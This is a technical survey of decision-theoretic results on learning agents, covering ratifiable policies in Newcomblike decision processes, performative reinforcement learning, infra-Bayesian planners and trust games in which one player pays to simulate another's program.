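An agent that chooses policies can also be unpredictable where this helps. As a comment on *Predictable Exploration* observes, an agent can predictably choose a policy whose actions are hard to predict. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski sketches how this could work in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict the agent's decisions but not the output of its random source. The agent chooses from a finite list of mixtures, one of which plays each move a third of the time. This mixture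 gives the best average result, and the agent can learn its value by trying it. The agent still has to guard against an opponent who loses on purpose for a while to mislead it.

To choose policies in advance, the agent can use the inductor twice. It uses the inductor's early beliefs to choose a rule for turning later beliefs into actions, then applies that rule to the inductor's later beliefs. In Garrabrant's problem with the coin, the agent chooses the rule before it knows how the coin will land, so it can choose to take the $10 on heads and the $5 on tails. It can also learn to take the $5 in the version without a coin, provided the predictor knows which policy it has chosen.

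Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) recommends this two-stage method, though Demski admits that it is "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight. Someone has to decide which stage of the inductor should choose the policy. The inductor's first beliefs are too poor to show when a policy should ignore later information. By a late stage, its beliefs already include information it would have been better to ignore, such as how the coin landed. There are also far too many possible policies to compare at an early stage, so the agent must limit itself to policies that depend on a few key beliefs, and Demski had no general rule for choosing them.

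### Stiennon's test environment

Stiennon then designed an environment that tests how well agents estimate the value of actions they do not take. The agent reports the payoff it expects from each action. The environment usually takes the action with the highest reported value, but with probability ε it takes a random one instead. The agent also receives an accurate description of its average behavior and an observation that shows whether the environment will explore in this round. A good agent earns a high payoff and accurately predicts the result of the action the environment takes.

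An agent can do fairly well by ignoring the observation, because exploration is then always possible and no action has probability 0. But the observation may contain useful information about the payoffs. If the agent uses all of it, it learns whether the environment will explore, and it again assigns some actions probability 0. The test thus separates the useful part of early exploration from the complications of a logical inductor.

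Stiennon found an agent that gets the highest possible payoff in this setting. It infers the hidden state of the world from the observation, forgets whether the environment is about to explore, and then estimates each action's payoff. This works because the hidden state is independent of the exploration. In rounds without exploration, its prediction for the chosen action is off by less than 4√ε times the largest possible payoff, with probability at least 1 − √ε. If the environment explores once in 10,000 rounds (ε = 0.0001), the error is under 4 per cent of the largest possible payoff at least 99 per cent of the time.

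The guarantee depends on excluding the hardest problems. Payoffs in this environment depend only on the action and the hidden state, so a troll cannot respond to the reason for an action. Stiennon expected the agent to refuse to cross if the environment included Troll Bridge. The approach also doesn't solve problems like Garrabrant's coin, and it relies on a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Stiennon suggested, without having worked out the details, that exploring at every stage of an inductor might answer the troll, because a troll that punishes exploration at one stage would leave the experiments at the previous stage unharmed.

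## What do learning agents settle on when rewards depend on their action probabilities?

Most reinforcement learners are much simpler than agents built on logical inductors. They try actions, keep a running estimate of each action's reward, and increasingly favour the actions with the highest estimates. In an ordinary environment this usually leads to a good policy. But if other people or programs respond to the agent's action probabilities, every change in its policy also changes the rewards for its actions.

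### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has states, actions, rules for the next state and the reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which both can also depend on the agent's policy. Its rules must cover actions that the policy never takes, so that one can ask whether the agent would gain by taking them.

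The motivating case is a self-driving car that other drivers exploit because they know it is cautious. Similarly, the success of one recommendation depends on the recommendation system's general policy, because someone may avoid a cat video they would enjoy if they expect the system to recommend mostly cat videos afterwards.

One could describe some of these cases as games, but game theory usually assumes that the other players choose their best response. A Newcomblike process allows any response, including that of a driver who knows only roughly how the car behaves and misjudges small risks.

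### Turning estimates into choices

A value-based learner keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward each action brings in each state. After taking an action, it moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the result. For example, if the estimate is 5, the reward is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5. In problems with several states, the result also includes the discounted value of the state the learner reaches. Q-learning and SARSA, two common methods, calculate that value slightly differently.

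The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions. An epsilon-greedy learner gives probability 1 − ε to the action with the highest estimate and divides the rest equally among the others. A softmax learner gives each action a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where the temperature τ is positive. If two actions have estimates of 6 and 5, a softmax learner takes the first 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99.995 per cent of the time at 0.1.

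Designers usually lower ε or the temperature over time, so the learner explores widely at first and later favors the actions that work best. An epsilon-greedy learner then always has one action that is much more likely than the others. A softmax learner can keep mixing if the gap between its value estimates shrinks as fast as the temperature.

### A settled policy has to be ratifiable

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. They assume that the learner eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimated values, and that these estimates become accurate if the policy converges. If the learner settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, it would eventually estimate that action's value as lower and take it less often. If an action it had abandoned were better, it would learn this through continued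 exploration. Common learning methods satisfy the accuracy assumption if the learner tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable, and rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the clear box holds 5. The predictor fills the closed box with probability *p*, the learner's probability of taking only that box. The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that settles on it earns 5, but would earn 10 by always taking only the closed box.

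In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learners such as SARSA learned to make the choice with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The choice a learner settles on in Newcomb's problem depends on how the simulated predictor works. If the predictor foresees each action with a fixed high accuracy, an ordinary learner learns that taking one box pays more than taking both.

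A continuous Newcomblike process always has at least one ratifiable policy. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that games have equilibria. A process can have several ratifiable policies, some much better than others. Suppose the learner plays a game against an opponent who draws moves from the same policy. Each gets a reward of 2 if both play A, 1 if both play B, and 0 otherwise. Always playing A and always playing B are both ratifiable. Playing A with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, because A and B then each have an expected reward of 2/3, but this is the lowest expected reward of any policy. A learner is unlikely to stay there, since playing A slightly more often makes A the better move.

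### A best policy that no learner can keep

If the agent stops exploring, its final policy only has to meet a weaker condition. The actions it still takes must all give the same reward, but an action it has stopped taking might give more. Bell and colleagues call such a policy weakly ratifiable. Every deterministic policy qualifies, including one-boxing. A learner that stopped taking both boxes after early bad luck could therefore keep earning 10 without discovering that taking both would now earn 15.

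In some problems, even this kind of ignorance can't keep the learner at the best policy. Suppose the agent takes the first of two actions with probability *p*, and the actions pay

first action: 1 − 100(*p* − 1/2)²

second action: −100(*p* − 1/2)².

Both payoffs fall steeply as the agent moves away from an even mixture, but the first action always pays 1 more than the second. The agent's average payoff is *p* − 100(*p* − 1/2)². Its slope, 1 − 200(*p* − 1/2), is zero at *p* = 101/200, so the agent does best by taking the first action 50.5 per cent of the time, which earns 0.5025 on average.

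This policy is not even weakly ratifiable, because it mixes two actions with different rewards. A learner using it would learn that the first action has the higher reward and would take it more often. The only ratifiable policy is to take the first action every time, which gives a reward of 1 − 100 × 1/4 = −24. The learner correctly estimates each action's reward at every stage, but it doesn't account for how its own shift towards the first action affects both rewards.

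### When an epsilon-greedy learner keeps changing its mind

In Death in Damascus, the even mixture is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An epsilon-greedy learner always gives one city probability 1 − ε, so it can't adopt this mixture. Its policy therefore never converges if it keeps exploring.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learner currently prefers Damascus. Death goes there with probability 0.99, so the learner usually survives its occasional trips to Aleppo. Those trips raise its estimate of Aleppo's value until it prefers Aleppo. Death then usually goes to Aleppo, and the learner eventually switches back to Damascus for the same reason. Its average payoff is only about 0.2 whichever city it prefers, while choosing each city with equal probability earns 5.

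The learner may visit each city about half the time over a long period, so its trip counts would match the frequencies of the best policy. But its payoff is close to zero, because on any given day it is almost certain to choose one particular city, and Death knows its current probabilities.

Bell and colleagues prove which long-run action frequencies are possible for learners that become almost deterministic in problems with one state. If such a learner takes several actions with long-run frequencies above zero, those actions must all give the same reward when taken with certainty. The learner gets nearly all its experience of an action during periods when it takes that action almost every time, so its estimate of the action's reward approaches the reward for taking it with certainty. It would abandon any action with a lower estimate than the others. For each of these actions, some other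 action must also look at least as good while the learner is taking the first almost every time, because otherwise the learner would never switch.

They also study an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. A learner that always goes to Aleppo gets 5, and one that always stays in Damascus gets 0. Because these payoffs differ, an epsilon-greedy learner's frequencies cannot settle on a mix of the two cities. If they settle at all, the learner goes to Aleppo practically all the time and earns about 5. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Either city then pays 6.67 on average, so this mixture is also ratifiable.

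### How slowly must a softmax learner cool?

A softmax learner can find that mixture if its temperature falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues set the temperature in round *n* to 1/*n*ᵏ and varied *k*, so a larger *k* meant faster cooling. They ran each learner for 5,000 rounds and counted a run as successful if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5. This threshold separates learners that mix from those that almost always go to Aleppo. The team did 20,000 runs for each *k* that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the pattern of success rates changed.

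Learners that cooled slowly reliably found the mixture. For example, at *k* = 0.3, the temperature after 5,000 rounds is about 0.078. A softmax learner then chooses Aleppo twice as often as Damascus when its estimate for Aleppo is just 0.054 higher, so it can keep the right odds with nearly equal estimates. With faster cooling, small random errors in the estimates are enough to make the learner strongly favor one city.

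The curve of success rates had a distinct kink at *k* = 0.5, and Bell and colleagues concluded that the kink was not an artefact of their experiments. A plausible explanation is that the chance error in an average of *n* results also shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*⁰·⁵. If the temperature falls faster than that, the errors become large relative to it.

### The Repellor Problem

Slow cooling is not always enough. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, with three actions arranged in a circle, to show that a softmax learner may be unable to converge even though it can represent the best policy. If the actions have probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, the average reward for an action is

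(probability of the next action) + 4 × 13³ × (the action's own probability) × (π₁ − 1/4)(π₂ − 1/4)(π₃ − 1/4).

The long second term is a bonus that applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. At an even mixture, the reward for each action is 1/3 plus a bonus of about 1.70, or 2.03 in total. This mixture is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Without the bonus, the average reward is at most 1/3.

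The learner cannot stay at the even mixture because the bonus is larger for whichever action it takes most. If the probabilities drift to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the first action's reward is about 2.05 and the others' are 2.00 and 2.01, so the learner takes the first action more often still. As the temperature falls, smaller differences between the estimates are enough to produce the same shift in probabilities. Far from the even mixture, the bonus is zero, and each action's reward rises with how often the learner takes the next action, with the first following the third. When the first action is common, the third therefore has the highest reward. The learner shifts to the third, which gives the second the highest reward, and then to the second, which gives the first the highest reward again.

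Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges here if its temperature falls to zero, it keeps exploring, and it uses the same learning rate for every action. The proof also assumes some randomness in the rewards, so that no two estimates are ever exactly equal.

### Rock-paper-scissors for someone who hates losing

The Repellor Problem is artificial, but a simple game seems to have the same effect. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10.

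The only ratifiable policy is to play each move one third of the time, and this is the worst possible policy. The opponent has the same policy, so wins and losses are equally likely, but a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. The even mixture wins a third of the time and loses a third of the time, for an average of −3. Always playing rock would draw every round and get 0, but it is not ratifiable because paper beats an opponent who is known to play rock.

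Bell and colleagues simulated five epsilon-greedy learners with ε = 0.01. The learners switched from one favourite move to another, and the periods between switches grew longer. Each move's estimated value was the average of all its past results, so changing it took more and more new results. Five softmax learners with a slowly falling temperature also failed to settle. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges here, and that the epsilon-greedy learner's long-run frequencies don't settle either.

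Ratifiability predicts where a learner can settle, but not whether settling there is good for it. In this game, a learner does better if it fails to converge. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 usually plays the same move as its opponent and loses only about 0.09 per round, compared with 3 at the ratifiable policy. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows its policy, however, some value-based learners learn the even mixture, which is best there.

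### Learning what a whole policy pays

A learner can avoid these errors by estimating the value of policies instead of actions. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a policy that takes one box with probability *p* earns 5 + 5*p* on average. Suppose a learner tries *p* = 0.49 for a while, then *p* = 0.51, and the predictor responds to each. The learner would average 7.45 and then 7.55, so it would start taking one box more often. A learner that compared actions over the same rounds would average about 10 when it took two boxes and about 5 when it took one, so it would take one box less often.

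Researchers have studied this approach in performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes its environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) distinguishes two goals. A performatively stable policy is the best response to the environment it brings about, much like a ratifiable policy. A performatively optimal policy earns the highest reward after the environment responds to it.

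The difference appears in a problem with one state and two actions. If the agent takes the first action with probability *p*, the first action gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.2*p* and the second gives 0.5 + 0.2*p*. The original example allows other small numbers in place of 0.2. The stable policy always takes the second action and gets a reward of 0.5. The optimal policy takes the first action a quarter of the time and gets an expected reward of 0.525, because a higher probability of taking the first action raises the reward for the second.

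Mandal and colleagues look for stable policies by repeated retraining. A developer deploys a policy, observes how the environment changes, finds the best policy for the changed environment while treating it as fixed, and deploys that one. They add a term to the objective that discourages concentrating on a few states and actions, and prove that retraining then converges if the environment changes little enough in response to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, such retraining would lead directly to taking both boxes.

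In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm changes the current policy slightly in random directions, measures each altered policy's reward in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better ones. They prove it can get as close as desired to the optimum if the environment responds smoothly, every state comes up often enough, and a bonus for randomizing is strong relative to the environment's response.

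However, the bonus changes which policy is best. In the version of Newcomb's problem that pays 5 + 5*p*, adding one unit of reward per unit of entropy (a standard measure of randomness) would move the best policy from *p* = 1 to *p* ≈ 0.993. The tests also take a lot of work. By Chen and Huang's bound, halving the error takes roughly 16 times as many policy evaluations. For self-driving cars, each evaluation would mean putting a slightly different car on the road and waiting for other drivers to get used to it.

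Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, calculate the direction of improvement by adding two terms to the usual formula. These account for how rewards and transitions change with the policy, so the learner needs a model of those changes. In one of their examples, a bank's lending decisions alter the credit scores of later applicants. They compared the method with two stability-seeking algorithms in a small grid world, using 20 random seeds and 1,000 rounds of updates. Their learner reached a value of about 18, or 11 with a bonus for randomizing, while Mandal and colleagues' retraining method stayed near 0.

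The simulation is better evidence for the method than its mathematical guarantee is. In the case Basu and colleagues work out in most detail, the guarantee allows a shortfall about as large as the highest total reward any agent could collect, so it doesn't rule out a poor result.

### When the environment reacts abruptly

Most of these results assume that small changes in policy have small effects. Suppose instead that Death always goes to the city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Aleppo if the two are equally likely. Then no policy is ratifiable, because an agent that favors either city would do better in the other, and an agent that chooses each with equal probability would do better to stay in Damascus.

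*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies agents that draw a new policy at random at the start of each episode. The environment responds to the policy drawn, not to the probability of drawing it. A mixture of policies is stable if no single policy would do better on average across the environments that the mixture produces.

This can restore stability in the example. On half the days, the agent stays in Damascus with probability 0.501, and on the other half with probability 0.499. Death is in Damascus on the first kind of day and in Aleppo on the second, so the agent earns an average of 4.99 on each. Any fixed policy would average 5 across the same days, so the agent could gain only 0.01 by switching to one. It can make this gap as small as it likes by moving both probabilities closer to one half.

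Mandal proves that if the policy doesn't affect how the agent moves between states, a learning algorithm can bring such a gap close to zero, however abruptly rewards respond. If the policy does affect these moves, in some problems every mixture leaves a substantial gap. A weaker kind of stability can always be achieved. It weights the gains from changing an action in each state by how often the agent's current policies visit that state. This test can miss a better plan that leads through states the agent now rarely visits.

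Stability of either kind doesn't imply a high reward. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is perfectly stable.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies, using a theory called infra-Bayesianism. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about the world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also leave some hypotheses without probabilities and judge each policy by its worst expected result among them. Their agent picks, from a finite list of policies that includes mixed ones, the policy whose worst expected result is best. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer who considered several probability distributions used a similar rule, but the prediction stayed fixed as he compared his options, whereas here it can change with the policy.

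In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 or nothing and the clear box contains 1. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the predictor fills the closed box with probability

*F* = *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The predictor behaves as if it draws an action from the agent's policy and then reports it correctly with probability α. It predicts one box if it draws one box and reports correctly, or draws two boxes and reports incorrectly. The probability of a one-box prediction is therefore *p*α + (1 − *p*)(1 − α), which simplifies to the formula above. At α = 1, the box is full with probability *p*, and at α = 0.5 it is full half the time whatever the agent does.

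The agent gets the contents of the closed box in either case, and the extra 1 if it takes both. Its average payoff is therefore

10*F* + (1 − *p*) = *p*(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α.

The payoff rises with *p* when the accuracy α is above 0.55 (20α > 11) and falls with *p* when α is below 0.55. Because the payoff is linear in *p*, the best policy is deterministic except at exactly 0.55, where every policy earns 5.5. The same calculation with the usual $1,000,000 and $1,000 gives the threshold of 50.05 per cent for EDT.

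| Predictor accuracy | Always take one box | Always take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 1 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on each side of 0.55 and earned the expected reward. Aryal and colleagues report that it also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version and the coordination game. The agent can mix only as precisely as its list of policies allows. If the list contained only multiples of one tenth, for example, the agent would go to Aleppo with probability 0.7 in the asymmetric game and earn 6.65 instead of 6.67.

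Aryal and colleagues' agent plans rather than learns. They give it the payoffs, the predictor's rule and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Bell and colleagues' learners start without any of this information, so Aryal and colleagues' results don't show that an infra-Bayesian learner would do better under the same conditions. Their agent takes one box because it compares policies and accounts for how each would change the prediction. The worst-case rule doesn't explain this choice, because the agent has no doubt about how the predictor works and its worst case is therefore the same as its expected payoff.

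### What the worst-case rule adds

Aryal and colleagues test the rule itself in problems without a predictor. In one, the first of two arms pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process may change both probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first arm had paid more for a long time, because the process might lower that arm's probability once the agent switched. Mixing would not help, since both arms can be at their worst at the same time.

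In another experiment, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better arm sometimes carries a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does learn from experience which arm is which, but it does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1 per cent. A Bayesian agent that used the correct figure did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

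When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it about 40 units short of the best possible policy in the median run, compared with 0.4 units for a Bayesian agent with the correct figure. None of these rewards depends on the agent's policy, so the experiment tests caution under uncertainty, not how to deal with a predictor.

The online series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* models agents that repeatedly face Newcomb's problem and similar problems, and relates the best policy in the repeated model to the best policy in the original problem. The result requires pseudocausality, which roughly means that the agent's payoff does not depend on what it would do in situations that its own policy makes impossible.

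Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor violates this condition. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, yet the box is empty because of what the agent would do in that situation. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent can see the million, and the condition holds. A little randomness in the predictor can thus give a learner the experience it needs, even if the learner's own policy is deterministic.

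## Does seeing an agent's probabilities give others reason to trust it?

Most of the predictors so far follow a fixed rule, such as filling a box with probability *p*. In a simulation game, the predictor is a player with its own interests, who decides whether a forecast is worth paying for. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies these games when the player can predict outcomes. A later paper by Kovařík and colleagues, on unpredictable randomisation, asks what happens when the player can predict only probabilities.

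As in the rock-paper-scissors example, Bob sends a program to act for him, and Alice may examine it before she moves. Examining it reduces her payoff by a fixed amount. She then makes whatever move is best for her, settling ties in Bob's favour. Bob must choose the program without knowing whether she will examine it. The analysis concerns Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own.

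### Foreseeing the action

In the main example, Bob's program asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can turn into a profit of $40,000. It can then share the profit equally or keep her money. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| | Program cooperates | Program betrays her |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice cannot examine the program, Bob does best to send one that betrays her, so she walks out and neither player earns anything.

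Now suppose Alice can pay 2 to foresee the program's action. If she always paid, Bob would always send a cooperative program, and Alice would earn 18 and Bob 20. But Alice could then save the 2 by trusting the program without looking, which would give Bob a reason to betray her. In equilibrium, both players therefore randomize.

If Bob's program betrays Alice with probability *d*, she earns an average of 20 − 120*d* by trusting it blindly and 18 − 20*d* by examining it. The two are equal when *d* = 0.02. If Alice examines the program with probability *s* and otherwise trusts it, Bob earns 20 by cooperating and an average of 100(1 − *s*) by betraying her. These are equal when *s* = 0.8. So Bob betrays Alice 2 per cent of the time, and she examines the program 80 per cent of the time. On average, she earns 17.6 and he earns 20.

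If examining reduced Alice's payoff by 1, Bob would betray her only 1 per cent of the time, but she would still have to examine 80 per cent of the time, because that figure depends only on Bob's payoffs.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every "generalised trust game" has an equilibrium that is better for both players if this kind of examination reduces Alice's payoff only slightly. In these games, both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if Bob could bind himself to a definite action. The equilibrium without trust can also remain. If Bob's program always betrays her, Alice has no reason to give up any payoff to examine it, and if she always walks out, Bob has no reason to send a better one.

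### Seeing only the odds

A program's exact action is either cooperative or not, but Bob can adjust its probabilities as finely as he likes. Suppose Alice pays 2 and learns that the program cooperates with probability *c*. She can't get the 2 back, so she will trust the program as long as

20*c* − 100(1 − *c*) ≥ 0,

which means that *c* is at least 100/120, or about 83.3 per cent.

When Alice trusts the program, Bob earns 100 − 80*c*, where *c* is the program's cooperation rate. He earns 20 if it always cooperates and 33.3 if it cooperates 83.3 per cent of the time, so he gains by lowering the rate to 83.3 per cent, the limit at which she would still trust it. At 85 per cent, Alice would earn 2 by trusting it, which would cover the cost of the examination. But Bob has no reason to stop at 85 per cent, because Alice has already paid for the examination by the time she sees the odds.

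At 83.3 per cent, trusting the program earns Alice nothing on average, so examining it leaves her 2 worse off than walking out. Bob might sometimes send a program that always betrays her, but she can avoid that loss by walking out without examining the program. She therefore never examines it, so Bob does best to betray her every time, and they return to the equilibrium without trust. Even if examining the program didn't reduce her payoff, Alice would only break even and Bob would take all the gains.

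### Partial trust

The result changes if Alice has a safer way to trust Bob. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that she could secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes but more secure banks. She and Bob would then each earn 10 if the program cooperated, and the program could steal only 25 from her if it didn't. The program cannot tell which way she has chosen to trust Bob.

Alice prefers full trust to partial trust when

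20*c* − 100(1 − *c*) ≥ 10*c* − 25(1 − *c*),

which means that *c* is at least 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. (The paper prints 88.3 per cent here and 83.5 per cent for the earlier limit, but its payoffs give 88.2 and 83.3.) Partial trust is better than walking out as long as *c* is at least 25/35, or about 71.4 per cent. The table shows the average payoffs, Alice's first, when she has examined the program, before subtracting her cost of 2.

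| Program's cooperation rate | Without partial trust | With partial trust |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| 88.2% | 5.9, 29.4 | 5.9, 29.4 |
| 85% | 2, 32 | 4.75, 12.25 |
| 83.3% | 0, 33.3 | 4.2, 12.5 |
| 71.4% | 0, 0 | 0, 14.3 |

If Alice can't choose partial trust, Bob's payoff keeps rising as he lowers his cooperation rate to 83.3 per cent. If she can, she switches to it as soon as the rate drops below 88.2 per cent, and his payoff falls from 29.4 to about 11.8. He therefore stops lowering the rate at 88.2 per cent, which leaves Alice 5.9, more than the examination costs.

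If Bob always sent this program, Alice would know its probabilities without examining it. In equilibrium, he sends it 92 per cent of the time and a program that always betrays her the other 8 per cent. Alice examines the program she receives with probability 9/29 (about 31 per cent) and otherwise gives it partial trust. When she examines it, she fully trusts the 88.2 per cent program and walks out if she finds the one that always betrays her.

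Neither player can gain by changing strategy. Alice earns 5.9 from the better program in 92 per cent of cases, whether she examines it or gives it partial trust. She loses 2 every time she examines, and partial trust without examination loses her 25 in 8 per cent of cases, which also averages 2. She therefore earns about 3.41 with either choice. Bob's 88.2 per cent program earns him 29.4 if Alice examines it and 11.8 if she doesn't, while the treacherous one earns him 0 if she examines it and 25 if she doesn't. Both programs average about 17.24 at the rate at which Alice examines.

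Both players therefore do better than they would without trust, and this remains true for any examination cost below about 4.8. But seeing the probabilities benefits Alice much less than foreseeing the program's action would, since with foresight she would earn 17.6 even with partial trust available.

### Which kinds of partial trust help?

Lending less money would not have the same effect. If Alice lent half as much, she would gain 10 from cooperation and lose 50 from betrayal. She would break even at the same cooperation rate as with full trust, 83.3 per cent, so Bob could still lower his rate to that point. The safer banks help because they halve Alice's gain but cut her possible loss by three quarters. The general theorem in Kovařík and colleagues requires a level of partial trust with a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust.

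Bob also has to value full trust highly enough. In the example, he earns 29.4 when Alice fully trusts his 88.2 per cent program. If he earned less than about 17.6, he would do better with a program that cooperates only 71.4 per cent of the time and receives partial trust. The proof uses the same strategies as the example. Bob mostly chooses a program that cooperates just often enough to receive full trust, and occasionally tries outright betrayal. Alice either examines the program or, without examining it, gives it the level of trust just below full.

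The benefit also disappears if the program can see how much Alice trusts it before it acts. It could then cooperate 83.3 per cent of the time after full trust and always betray her after partial trust. Full trust would again earn her nothing on average and partial trust would lose her 25, so she would have no reason to pay for an examination.

This is true of every finite game in which Bob's program sees Alice's move first, provided that the program never chooses a reply when another would be better for both players. The program can respond to whichever move Bob wants by giving Alice exactly what she could have guaranteed herself anyway, and respond to her other moves as harshly as that condition allows. Examining the program then costs her money and gains her nothing. The original trust game is an example, since the program's choice matters only after Alice has trusted it.

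### Agreeing on what to do

Examination can also help when the players have to choose the same project as well as trust each other. In one example, there are two projects, and each player picks a project or stays out. They get nothing if they pick different projects, and a player who stays out gets 1. If they meet in a project, Alice chooses whether to trust the program and the program chooses whether to cooperate:

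- If she trusts it and it cooperates, both earn 20.
- If she trusts it and it betrays her, she loses 99 and Bob earns 40.
- If she walks out, Bob loses 99 and she earns 10 in one project or 9 in the other.

Without examination, both players stay out. Bob's program would betray Alice if she trusted it, so she would walk out, and he would lose 99.

Even when Alice can see Bob's probability of cooperating, he can lower it until trusting him is no better for her than walking out. In the project where walking out pays 10, he has to cooperate 109 times in 119, or 91.6 per cent of the time. In the other project, 108 times in 119 is enough. Alice therefore prefers the first project, where she earns 10, and Bob slightly prefers the second, where he earns 21.8 instead of 21.7. Both do much better than they would by staying out.

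In equilibrium, Bob mostly sends a program for Alice's favourite project and sometimes sends one for his own. Alice has a reason to pay to examine the program because she learns which project to join. If the examination costs 0.9, Bob sends the program for his own favourite 10 per cent of the time, and Alice earns 9 on average. To keep Bob from always choosing his favourite, she has to examine the program 129 times in 130.

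Kovařík and colleagues warn that this equilibrium is fragile. If Bob chose his favourite project slightly too often, Alice would start examining every program, and he would respond by choosing his favourite every time. She would then learn nothing from examining programs and would stop, so Bob could betray her, and both would end up staying out.

Examination is less valuable when trust isn't a problem and the players only need to meet. Suppose each earns 1 if they go to the same one of two cafés. If both choose at random, they average 0.5 each, and examination that takes little effort lets them do better. But it can't beat agreeing on a café, which is an equilibrium even without examination.

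### Passwords and other secrets

Unlike in the examples so far, Alice can do worse by foreseeing an action than by seeing only its odds, because some cooperation depends on one player keeping a secret. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a joint business that would earn Alice and Bob 100 each. Bob then protects his share with a four-letter password. If Alice guesses it, she ends up with 200, but a wrong guess sends her to jail, at a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try to guess.

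If she could easily foresee the exact password, she would steal his money. Bob would expect this and refuse to start the business, so both would lose 100. If she could see only the program's probabilities, she would learn that every password was equally likely, and Bob could safely take part.

Kovařík and colleagues add a password stage to the partial-trust game to show that both players can be better off when Alice sees less. A wrong guess loses her twice as much as a right one gains, so even three equally likely passwords deter her from guessing. If she sees only Bob's probabilities, there is still an equilibrium in which both gain from partial trust. If she can foresee his actions for only a small loss of payoff, Bob almost always refuses to play.

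Bob gets this protection only if the program draws the password after the examination, from a source that Alice can't reconstruct.

### Can one tell in advance whether examination will help?

Examination can even hurt the person who does it. In one game from Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, Alice chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
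| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for Bob, so without examination Alice plays down and gets 2. But if Bob knows that she will foresee his move and respond to it, he plays right. Her best reply is then up, so she gets only 1, while his payoff rises from 1 to 2. In other games, both players benefit only when examination reduces the examiner's payoff, but not by too much.

No simple rule is likely to sort these cases. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether seeing the odds creates an equilibrium better than all the existing ones is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This holds whether "better" refers to Alice's payoff, Bob's, both, or their total.

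The proof starts with a puzzle about a network that has two groups of points and links only between the groups. The puzzle is to find *k* points in each group such that every chosen point in one group is linked to every chosen point in the other. The proof turns this into a game in which each player names a point and both earn 1 if the two points are linked. A player who names any point more than 1/*k* of the time can be exploited, so each has to spread their choices over at least *k* points. They can therefore earn 1 each in equilibrium only if the puzzle has a solution.

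The game also contains two identical trust games, in which the players earn nothing without examination. With examination, Bob earns 1 and Alice earns 1 minus the cost of examination. Examination therefore improves on the best existing equilibrium only if the puzzle has no solution, so anyone who could always tell whether examination helps could also solve the puzzle.

Bob only has to consider programs at the points where Alice's best response is about to change. In the partial-trust game, these are the programs that cooperate 88.2 per cent of the time, 71.4 per cent of the time or never. The number of such programs can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so small games are much easier to analyse.

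### Holding out for better odds

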